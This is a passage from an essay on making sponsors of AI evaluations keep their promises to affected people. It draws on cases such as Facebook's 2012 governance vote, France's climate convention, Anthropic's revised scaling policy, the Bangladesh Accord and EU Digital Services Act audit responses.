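In December, 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 voted for the changes, a majority of 88%. Facebook adopted the changes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012), the company's vice-president for communications, pointed out that less than 1% of users had voted despite emails and notices in their news feeds. He said users' written comments had led to some clarifications, for instance on how Facebook shared information with its affiliates, and that the company would look for better ways to involve people. Users could still comment on later changes but could no longer vote on them.

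Facebook applied its 30% turnout rule as promised, and an outside auditor confirmed the count. The votes would have looked like L4 on the Democracy Levels scale, because user comments could trigger them automatically, but the turnout rule reduced them to L1.

The rule failed in two ways that the sponsor of a much smaller evaluation could repeat. First, Facebook set the threshold as a percentage of active users, so the number of votes required grew fivefold as the company grew. Users had no control over who counted as active, and DW noted criticism that the definition included people who had not necessarily visited the site. Second, and more seriously, only Facebook could waive the rule. It waived the rule in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, and enforced it in December 2012, when they disagreed.

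### "Without filter" in France

The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate were randomly selected citizens, so the convention did not depend on turnout. President Emmanuel Macron asked them how France could cut its carbon emissions by 40% by 2030, and they met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. In January 2020 he promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations.

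Macron promised to submit the proposals of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, and its members took this to mean that nobody would reword or adapt what they had written. But parliament could still amend or reject the proposals, as the members acknowledged. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the episode a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep.

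"Without filter" also allows no exceptions, yet Macron made three, which he called his "jokers", after seeing the 149 proposals. According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, he refused a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

Weak support among the members cannot explain all three refusals. Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* reports that the cut in the speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h passed with only 60%, but Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* gives 76% for the preamble. If Macron had said in advance that he would forward only proposals with two-thirds support, he could have refused the speed limit cut and kept his word, but he would still have had to accept the preamble.

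Counts of how many proposals were implemented vary widely. European Alternatives, an advocacy group, counted 15 as effectively implemented after parliament debated the government's climate law in 2021, about a tenth of the total. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and another 51% in a modified form. The later count had four more years of policy to draw on, but much of the disagreement is about modified proposals. For example, the Convention wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, but Natura Sciences reported that the government proposed a lesser offence. Someone judging the Convention by its influence would call this a partial success, but it still broke the "without filter" promise.

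At their last meeting, the Convention's members gave the government's response an average score of 2.5 out of 10 for whether it would allow France to meet the emissions target, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. Averchenkova and colleagues, taking a longer view, find that the Convention had more effect than people generally assume and put some measures on the agenda that had not been part of the political debate. The government favoured incentives over regulation and responded more readily to detailed recommendations. A more modest promise might have led to the same laws with less anger.

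### Which proposals Spanish towns carried out

Local governments choose among proposals in much the same way. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed proposals from 39 participatory processes that Spanish municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. The processes ranged from citizen advisory councils to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum of public money. They took up to 20 proposals from each process and, at least three years later, used documents and 162 interviews to find out what the municipality had done about them. They did not count a proposal as implemented if the municipality had formally accepted it but done nothing further.

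They had reliable information on 571 proposals, including the final outcome of 555. Towns had fully implemented 36% of these 555, modified or only partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or abandoned about 32%. Towns fully implemented all the sampled proposals in only four of the 39 processes, and fully implemented none in three.

Font and colleagues then estimated how much each of several factors changed a proposal's chance of full implementation when the others stayed the same.

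| Comparison | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Strong support from both politicians and officials, or not | 46% against 17% |
| Low cost, or high cost | 49% against 24% |
| Outside funding available, or not | 49% against 31% |
| Fits existing practice, or challenges it | 42% against 26% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information, or none of these | 45% against 24% |
| Participatory budgeting, or another kind of process | 51% against 30% |

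Internal support was the strongest predictor, while the town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no clear difference. Font and colleagues suggest that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any participation, because the administration already wanted them. So even a sponsor that did not choose the questions can report high uptake (the share of findings that led to a change) without having been influenced by participants.

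The participatory budgeting result is the best evidence here for setting money aside in advance. The council has usually committed the funds before residents decide how to spend them, but residents often help oversee the work afterwards too, and the study cannot separate the effect of the early commitment from the effect of the oversight. The towns were also not assigned to participatory budgeting at random, so those that chose it may already have been more willing to share power.

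The figures for all processes may be too favourable. The researchers could not find processes that left no records, and they relied partly on accounts from municipal staff, though they checked these with other people. Many of the proposals were also small. An AI developer whose evaluators question a product's purpose should expect results like those of the towns in the lower half of each comparison.

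### A promise that a company made to itself

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons. The policy set levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

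This promise depended on how capable Anthropic's models had become, and it was not made to a community. No group of affected people had a vote or a finding to defend. But the promise was more specific than most that sponsors make to the public, and Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

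Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new policy therefore makes the commitment to delay conditional. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds. Its other safety plans are now public goals on which it will grade its own progress, and it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), a later revision clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit,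 as it always was.

The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The argument about competition is serious, since a pause that only hands the lead to a less careful company could do harm. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. If its promise would lapse unless they did the same, Anthropic could have said so then, and outsiders would have known how far to rely on it.

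The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company could introduce the required safeguards at reasonable cost. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be much harder to provide. Spanish councils were also more likely to carry out proposals that cost them little.

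Like Facebook, Anthropic controlled the procedure for changing its promise. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need consent from anyone outside the company. The Tigrinya clause has the same gap, so it needs an eighth item that prevents the city from changing the promise between the start of testing and the end of the 60 days unless the 40 residents agree.

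### Small samples and unsafe demands

Sponsors have a defensible reason for not wanting to bind themselves in advance. Participants in an evaluation may be few and unrepresentative, or may ask for something dangerous. The 589,141 Facebook users who voted against the changes were a self-selected group out of a billion, so nobody can infer from the vote what most users wanted. A company that serves millions shouldn't have to rebuild its product because 40 people in one city dislike it.

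A narrow scope answers much of this, because a fault is just as real when an untypical person finds it. If a Tigrinya speaker shows that the chatbot gives wrong advice about appeals, anyone can ask the same question and check the answer. Representativeness matters more when people judge how formal the chatbot should sound, or how often a fault occurs. Forty residents in their twenties may never ask the questions a pensioner would. The city can commit to correcting every fault the advisers confirm and treat most preferences as advice. Letting the residents choose the word for "appeal" is a reasonable exception, because a poor choice does little damage and the city can reverse it.

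The sponsor needs the power to override unsafe demands. For example, the testers might want the chatbot to tell applicants which income they can get away with not declaring, and the city would have to refuse. OpenAI likewise declined to adopt some of the preferences in its survey on the Model Spec. Font and colleagues accept that Spanish councils may have sound reasons to reject or alter a proposal, but regard public explanations as crucial in such cases. Because a project team with a launch date will be tempted to interpret "safety" too broadly, the model clause gives the decision to the ombudsman and limits the grounds for an override to illegality and danger.

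The sponsor can also make the commitment conditional on a sound process. For example, the city might be bound only if all 40 residents take part and they come from several districts. Such a condition is fair if the evaluators can meet it and the sponsor cannot prevent them from doing so. If the city did the recruiting, it could avoid its commitment by recruiting only 39 residents.

The promise must also cover what happens if the condition is not met. Under Facebook's rule, low turnout left the company free to do as it liked. The opposite rule, with no change unless 30% of users voted, would have permanently prevented any change to its documents. Facebook could have avoided this choice by polling a random sample of users and agreeing beforehand to follow the majority. A sample of 1,000 would have measured opinion to within about three percentage points, provided that most of those invited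 answered. For the chatbot, the sensible default is to delay the launch until enough residents have tested it.

A city is unlikely to sign a clause that covers everything its residents might conclude. The 40 testers may decide that someone about to lose her home should talk to a person instead of a chatbot. A promise about wrong answers doesn't cover that conclusion. If the chatbot makes ten or fewer serious errors and the vendor corrects them, the city can launch it despite the testers' objection.

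## Contracts, laws and purchasing rules that let outsiders enforce the promise

Under the Tigrinya promise, the city must take its chatbot offline if the chatbot launches in breach of the terms. But a city that breaks the other terms could break this one too, unless someone outside the city can enforce it.

An outsider who wants to enforce the promise first needs *standing*, the right to bring a case. Suppose the city launches the chatbot although 14 answers were seriously wrong, and a Tigrinya-speaking tenant goes to court. The judge may dismiss her case because the city made its promise to the 40 testers and not to her. If she has standing, she still needs the advisers' count as evidence and a remedy that the court can order. If the case takes two years, the vendor may have replaced the chatbot before she wins.

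Garment workers in Bangladesh had similar difficulties with foreign clothing brands until unions negotiated a contract that dealt with most of them.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. Three weeks later, unions and clothing companies signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Forty brands and retailers joined at first, and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The contract put the main duties on the brands because they placed the orders, even though they did not own the factories.

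1. *Inspection.* A safety inspector whom no brand, union or factory employed examined the factories. A committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization hired the inspector, but could not interfere without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
2. *Publication.* The inspector sent each report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives within two weeks, and published it within six.
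3. *Repair.* The brands had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed dates. They also had to agree prices that let it afford the work, or help in another way, such as a loan.
4. *Pressure on the factory.* If a factory refused to cooperate, its customers had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
5. *Pressure on the brand.* A union could take a brand to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, in which private judges settle the dispute. A court in the brand's home country could enforce their decision.

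By March 2018, inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in the 1,621 factories then covered and had verified that 97,235 of those hazards (74%) were repaired, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018). In 2013, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap workers in a fire, and almost all later fixed this. Inspectors temporarily evacuated 50 buildings at severe risk of collapse. Another 96 factories lost the right to supply any of the brands for failing to make repairs. But 1,247 factories were behind schedule, and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms.

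The repair rate for hazards found in the original inspections had risen to 90% by October 2018, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), though this includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. The agreement's successor, the International Accord (2023), counted 170,000 problems over ten years, of which 140,000 had been corrected.

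These figures combine the effect of the contract with that of the disaster, which also brought pressure from foreign governments. Prices and wages, which the contract did not cover, give some indication of the cause. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% in the years after the collapse, and that the minimum wage lost about 6% of its dollar value after a rise in 2013. Buyers kept pushing suppliers' prices down while the buildings became safer, so general goodwill towards the workers is unlikely to explain the repairs.

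### What the unions won in arbitration

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor made the repairs affordable. The unions could see from published inspection reports which factories were late.

The first brand settled after 17 months and the second after 15 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). The arbitrators had agreed to hear the claims but never ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract. They also ordered that the brands' names stay secret, which spared the companies public embarrassment.

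The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). None of the brand's known suppliers had completed their repairs when the case began. A year later, one supplier had gone from completing about 50% of its repairs to over 90%, but many others were still near 50%. The unions' lawyers had worked for free.

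An individual worker could not start an arbitration, but she could complain confidentially to the safety inspector, and workers had made 571 complaints by March 2018. In one case Anner describes, a factory fired a member of its safety committee for taking part and had to reinstate the worker after an investigation. Workers could also refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, which protected them the same day, long before an arbitrator could.

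### Audits that workers could not enforce

Before the Accord, many brands relied on voluntary audits. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi burned down in 2012, killing more than 250 workers, weeks after it received a certificate for good labour conditions. The certification company TÜV Rheinland audited a factory in Rana Plaza a few months before the building collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*, the audit described the building as being of "good construction quality".

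Workers who went to court over such arrangements found that they had nothing to enforce. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, decided by a US appeals court in 2009, employees of Walmart's suppliers in five countries relied on the company's code of conduct. They alleged that only 8% of its audits in 2004 had been unannounced and that inspectors were under pressure to write favourable reports. The judges assumed the allegations were true but still dismissed the case. Under its supply contracts, Walmart "will undertake affirmative measures" such as inspections, but the judges read this as a right to inspect, not a duty. Walmart could enforce its suppliers' promise of decent conditions, but the workers could not make it do so.

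| | Walmart's supplier code | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Walmart or a firm it chose | An inspector independent of the brands |
| Was there a duty to inspect? | No, according to the court | Yes, at least once for every covered factory |
| Who could bring a claim against the brand? | Not the workers | The unions that had signed |
| What could they win? | Nothing | A decision that courts would enforce |

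Victims of Rana Plaza fared no better when they sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw and the auditor Bureau Veritas. An Ontario court held that they had sued too late under Bangladeshi law and that their negligence claim could not succeed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit*.

A city's contract with a chatbot vendor could leave residents in the same position as Walmart's workers. Under the rule the American judges applied, someone who has not signed a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant her to have that right. If the contract merely allows the city to test the chatbot, residents have no grounds for complaint if the city never does. The contract should require the city to test the chatbot and name a residents' association that may enforce this duty. Having the association sign the contract would be safer still.

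Companies may refuse such terms. Gap declined to sign an earlier binding agreement in October 2012 and kept its own monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. In the sponsor model's terms, the agreement screened Gap out. The Rana Plaza collapse six months later made it much harder for other brands to refuse a binding agreement.

### How far the comparison with AI carries

In an AI version of the Accord, the city would take the brand's place and the vendor would take the factory's. An association of disabled residents could sign a contract with the city that required it to make the vendor correct any faults the residents found. If the city failed to do so, the association could take it to arbitration.

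However, the city would have less influence over its supplier. A factory that ignored the inspector could lose all 220 brands at once, but losing one city might hardly affect a large AI developer, so cities would probably have to buy together. The residents would also need money. Global unions have permanent staff, and the brands paid up to $500,000 a year each for the inspections. Few groups of benefit claimants could afford a long dispute unless the sponsor had to fund them.

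The engineers in Bangladesh worked from established building standards, and two of them would usually agree on whether a fire door was missing. People evaluating a chatbot might not agree on whether it is condescending, so the contract must define a fault precisely enough for an arbitrator to recognise one. Engineers also did most of the inspecting, so the Accord is better evidence for letting affected people enforce findings than for letting them make the findings.

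Delay is a bigger problem for AI because a chatbot could go through several underlying models in the 15 months it took to settle the quicker arbitration. One remedy, based on the workers' right to stay out of an unsafe building, would be to let any resident insist that a human adviser handle her claim while a dispute is going on.

### Oakland's surveillance law

Some American cities have put outside review into law. Under a surveillance-technology ordinance, police and other city departments must explain how they would use a technology, such as licence-plate cameras, and get the council's approval in public. Oakland, California, passed one in 2018. In *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*, the civil-liberties lawyer Ozer explained that the city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each proposal before the council votes. The commission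 considers whether the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and whether the proposal protects civil rights.

Commission members have helped shape the law itself. In 2019, two of them proposed banning facial recognition, which Oakland's police were not using at the time, CityLab (2019) reported. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits biometric surveillance and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. Banning a technology the police do not yet use is much easier than taking away one they rely on.

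Oakland's licence-plate cameras were a harder case because the police already used about 290 of them, supplied by Flock Safety. In October 2025, the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract, partly because outsiders might get the data (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). Two commissioners resigned the following month, and one sued the police department. More than 100 people then signed up to speak at a council committee meeting, most of them against the contract. The committee split 2–2, which blocked the contract for the time being (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025).

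In December, the full council voted 7 to 1 to approve a two-year contract worth about $2 million, with conditions listed in Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*. The city may not share data with immigration authorities, new data-sharing needs two approvals, and independent auditors must check the system every quarter. The city must also invite competing bids within 18 months. The conditions address the commission's worry about data-sharing, though the residents who came to speak may have influenced them as much as the commission did.

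The commission's advice was therefore L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, even though the law required the city to obtain it. Residents can insist on a review and a public vote, but seven council members can still approve the cameras. An advisory commission may have most of its influence on proposals that the police drop or rewrite before a hearing, which these votes don't include.

Cities also differ in what residents can do when officials break the rules. Under the Berkeley Municipal Code, a resident must give the city written notice and wait 90 days for it to correct the violation before asking a court to step in, and only the council can cancel a surveillance contract. Under the Sebastopol Municipal Code, anyone can sue over a violation, and courts cannot accept evidence that the city gathered in breach of the rules. The limit on evidence gives the police their own reason to comply, because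 they could lose a criminal case.

### Federal rules on consulting the public

The US government has also told its agencies to consult people about the AI they use. In 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for two categories of AI, those that could affect people's rights and those that could affect their safety. Agencies had to consult affected communities about systems in the first category, but not about systems that could affect only safety. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one called "high-impact" AI, as ML Strategies noted.

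Much of the older policy survived. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. They can still exempt a system from some of these rules but must now disclose the exemption publicly. They must also consult "end users and the public" and incorporate their feedback, as summarized in Epstein Becker Green's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*.

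The change from "affected communities" to "end users" could matter because the end user of a fraud-detection program may be a caseworker, while the family whose benefits she stops counts only as a member of the public. An agency could interview its own staff at length, invite general comments online and never talk to such a family.

M-25-21 was still in force in December 2025, when OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to report their high-impact systems. But such a memorandum is an instruction from one part of the government to another, so people whom an agency failed to consult would probably struggle to enforce it in court. A new administration can also rewrite it, as the current one did with the previous memorandum after about a year.

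### A citizens' council for federal contracts

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposed using government purchasing to give the public a say in how AI models behave. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions, which are documents that specify a model's behaviour, like Anthropic's for Claude. A developer would have to train a model on one of the three to sell it to the federal government. No government has adopted the idea, and Frazier warns that the details may contain fatal flaws.

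Council members would take a three-month course on AI, then serve for two years. They would choose from documents submitted by AI companies and research organisations, or by members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would check the submissions for risks and evaluate models trained on the chosen ones. If AI advanced enough to make a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the council back to amend it.

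Developers could ignore the council if they were willing to give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. As in the sponsor model, this raises the value of taking part until even a reluctant company accepts the terms.

However, the companies would have considerable influence over the choice. They would submit their own constitutions, and industry experts would help write the course materials. A developer whose own document was among the three would not have to change anything. If none of the three suited it, the proposal would let it train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else.

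The rule would also need a test of whether a model follows its constitution, with a pass mark and a consequence for failing. OpenAI's own measurements showed that its models still had significant room to improve in following the Model Spec, although Frazier is confident that such documents shape models effectively. Competitors might enforce the rule, since companies that lose a bid for a federal contract can generally challenge the award. The citizens who chose the constitution would have no comparable right unless the law gave them one.

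A hundred Americans chosen at random may also include no one who speaks Tigrinya or has appealed a benefits decision. The council could set broad principles for a model, but somebody would still have to ask the people who depend on a particular system whether it works for them.

### Licences that keep control with a community

Communities that own something a developer needs can set their own conditions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has about 1,000 hours of recorded Māori speech and has built language tools from material that people agreed to contribute. The contributors keep ownership, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

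Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* is named after a Māori word for guardianship, which the broadcaster keeps. Developers may not use its speech-recognition service for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori language data (Kukutai, 2024). Te Hiku may also change the licence as it sees fit. Facebook and Anthropic kept the same right over their promises, but here it belongs to the people whose language the licence protects.

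No court appears to have enforced this licence or a similar one. Te Hiku can presumably cut off a customer who breaks the terms, since it runs the service. It would find it harder to stop a company that copied recordings from the internet without agreeing to the licence. New Zealand law cannot protect the database, according to a 2024 news report cited in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*. Taiuru has proposed five more licences based on Te Hiku's, but they could be hard to enforce for the same reasons.

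Another Māori group, Te Kāhui Raraunga, is planning a storage network that Māori organisations would control (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*). An organisation that holds its own recordings can refuse a developer access without going to court, though it cannot get back what a company has already copied.

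## Published responses and the duty to give reasons

The unions that took two clothing brands to arbitration over Bangladeshi factories knew which repairs were late because the inspectors published their reports. People who test a chatbot rarely get similar information about what the sponsor does with their findings, though the sponsor may thank them in a press release a few months later. To hold the sponsor to its promise, they need a published response that states, for each finding, what the sponsor will do or why it will do nothing. In the model of the sponsor's choice, published responses raise *q*, the probability that outsiders detect an ignored result. They add little to *L*, the loss the sponsor then suffers, so they work best alongside a contract or law that increases that loss.

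### A response register

A sponsor can publish its responses in a register with one entry for each finding. Each entry needs eight fields.

1. *Finding.* What went wrong, in the evaluators' own words, with an example that a stranger could repeat.
2. *Raised by.* The person or group who found the fault, under a pseudonym if they prefer. They can then object if the sponsor has misunderstood them.
3. *Decision.* Accepted, accepted in part, or refused.
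4. *Reason.* Why the sponsor decided this, including its reply to the main argument on the other side.
5. *Responsible person.* A named official with enough authority to get the work done.
6. *Date due.* A day on the calendar, after which anyone can call the fix late.
7. *Evidence of change.* The results of the same test before and after the fix.
8. *Status.* Open, fixed, refused or reopened, and who last confirmed it.

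Suppose the disabled residents who tested the housing-benefit chatbot report that it gives wrong advice about appeals. The city could answer in either of these ways.

| Field | A real answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | When a user writes that the city has refused her claim, the chatbot tells her to file a new one. It should tell her to appeal. It got 9 of 12 test questions wrong on 3 March. | Residents would like clearer language about refusals. |
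| Raised by | Disabled residents' testing group | Workshop participants |
| Decision | Accepted in part | Noted |
| Reason | People who file a new claim lose the missed months, so the advice must change. The chatbot will not write the appeal itself, as the group asked, because it invented facts in 4 of 10 trial letters. | We value all feedback and are always improving our services. |
| Responsible person | Jan Novak, head of the benefits office | Digital team |
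| Date due | 30 April | Ongoing |
| Evidence of change | The same 12 questions on 24 April, none wrong, with all the answers published | The vendor updated the chatbot in April. |
| Status | Fixed; the testing group confirmed it on 28 April | Under review |

If the chatbot tells another resident in May to file a new claim, she cannot use the evasive answer to show that the city has failed. Everything in that answer may be true, and the chatbot's language about refusals may well be clearer than before. With the real answer, she can repeat one of the 12 questions, compare the result with the published one and ask Jan Novak to reopen the entry.

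The real answer also includes a refusal. The group wanted the chatbot to write appeals, and the city said no for a reason the group can dispute, for instance by asking to see the ten letters. A register of refusals with reasons like this one is more useful than one in which the city has "noted" everything.

Evaluators should be able to add entries themselves. If only the sponsor's staff can add them, a finding may go unanswered because nobody recorded it, as happened to objections to a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

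### How strong the duty to answer can be

In the weakest arrangement, the sponsor responds voluntarily. OpenAI did this when it published lists of the Model Spec changes it had adopted and rejected after its public survey. Such lists are useful, but a company with no obligation to publish them can leave out an awkward item or stop publishing them.

A stronger duty is "comply or explain", which requires the sponsor to either follow a recommendation or publicly give reasons for refusing it, often by a deadline. Meta, for example, has a deadline for answering advice from its Oversight Board. A sponsor that doesn't respond breaks the rule, but one that gives a poor reason may not, unless somebody has the power to reject that reason.

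Under the strongest duty to give reasons, a court can review those reasons and suspend or cancel a decision if the reasons do not address a serious objection. The sponsor still doesn't have to agree with the objection.

### Comply or explain in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains a comply-or-explain duty for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it complies with the law. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Anything less than a positive rating should normally come with a recommendation.

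Article 37(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, then gives the company one month to adopt an implementation report. The company must explain how it will carry out the recommendations and must justify any refusal.

The auditors are mostly large accounting firms, so these reports show how the duty to answer works, not how evaluation by affected people works. Still, the official template is much like the register above. It has fields for each planned measure, its timing, its results with links, and the reasons for any refusal, but no field for a responsible person.

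Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative overall result in the first year, so nearly all of them had findings to answer. The label sounds worse than it is, because a platform receives it for failing a single obligation.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers 352 obligations across five services. The auditor, EY, gave 21 negative ratings, and Google said it had already dealt with 18 of them. Nine of those were left over from the previous year's audit, which suggests that repeated audits with published answers get some problems fixed.

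Google gave both kinds of answer to one finding in the report. EY found that 24 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were missing in at least one of the 24 official EU languages. One set was missing in 16 languages, and Google published it in all 16 by June 2025 and gave links to two of the new versions. The other 23 sets were each missing in two languages, and EY recommended publishing those as well. Google replied that YouTube would "assess those policies" and then take measures "to the extent necessary and appropriate". It said it was working within EY's deadline of 28 February 2026, but it could meet that deadline without translating any of them.

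Companies only have to answer what the auditor finds. Meta (2024) described two findings it had already dealt with and three still open, which mostly required more detail in its transparency report. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counted 14 provisions, including those on protecting children and assessing risks to society, that EY had declined to assess for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating Meta. Campaigners had also complained that recommendations based on profiling did not stay off after Facebook users switched them off. EY's report did not mention this complaint, so Article 37(6) did not require Meta to answer it.

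### Merged, easy and endless answers

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first year, was a more critical auditor. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) has 37 entries, and in at least 12 of them the company rejected the recommendation outright.

Some of these refusals included substantive reasons. FTI wanted X to email advertisers whenever it restricted their ads from earning money. X replied that the law does not require email and that advertisers check the advertising tool often anyway. Advertisers can dispute both points. X also defended its separate review of complaints about high-profile accounts, saying that more experienced analysts make fewer mistakes where a mistake would do more damage. FTI had been unable to verify that these accounts faced the same standards as everyone else. X's answer did not settle that, but the disagreement is public.

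Other entries show how a sponsor can meet a duty to respond without giving much of an answer, for example by merging findings until nobody can recognise them. FTI recommended that X's advertising tool include a way to reach the complaints system when a decision affects payment. X replied that this belonged with its work on the notices it sends to users, and entered "Not applicable" as the date. In its entries on those notices, X promised to check that they mention the available ways to complain, but did not promise to add the option FTI had asked for. A register can prevent this if the sponsor must keep each original finding visible when grouping several together, and if the person who raised it can ask for a separate answer.

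A sponsor can also act mainly on the easy findings. X agreed to remove the word "might" from "You might be seeing this ad" where it did not apply. It also repaired a contact page and listed seven languages in which users could now find the right forms. FTI had asked for the forms on the pages in all EU member states' languages. X may not have had the page in the others, but because it published links, a reader in Poland could check. But X refused to carry out a full risk assessment of its recommendation systems or to introduce stronger age checks. If every finding counts equally, removing a word raises the company's uptake as much as carrying out a full risk assessment would. A sponsor should therefore report serious findings separately and define "serious" before the evaluation.

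The third problem is a response that stays "under review" with no end date. In five of its refusals, X said that the European Commission was investigating the same obligations and that X would await the decision. FTI's advice might have conflicted with that decision. But three of the five refusals concerned deceptive design and advertising transparency. The Commission had already told X in July 2024 that it appeared to be breaking the rules in both areas, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. X adopted its implementation report that September and gave no date by which it would stop waiting.

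The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency obligations. Albert noted in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the Commission's investigation of how X manages risks to society was still open at the time.

By then the five findings had disappeared from the register. X had replaced FTI with another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including all five on which X had said it would wait. BDO had made no recommendations on these provisions, and in the implementation report adopted that September, X (2025) marked all ten entries "Not applicable". None of the entries mentions the fixes that X had promised the year before. X may have made them, since BDO rated the other provisions favourably, but readers cannot tell from the register.

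BDO did not check the answers either. In its audit report for X (2025), it gave no assurance about anything in the implementation report.

Two rules would close these gaps. First, an unresolved entry should stay in the register until the person who raised it, or an independent reviewer, agrees to close it, even if the sponsor hires a different evaluator. Second, "under review" status should expire on the date in the entry. If the city has not decided by then, the recommendation could take effect by default, or the decision could pass to the ombudsman.

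### Reasons a court can review

US federal agencies face the strongest kind of duty to give reasons when they make most regulations. Under a procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes the final rule with its reasons. The agency must respond to significant objections, though it may reject them. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary or capricious". The Supreme Court applies that label to a decision that is not "reasonable and reasonably explained" (quoted in Power Magazine).

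The central issue in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) was whether the agency had failed to answer an objection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its ozone standards in 2015, and states had to submit plans that also addressed pollution drifting into neighbouring states. The EPA later announced that it intended to reject more than 20 of these plans and proposed a single federal plan to replace them, according to Justia's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024).

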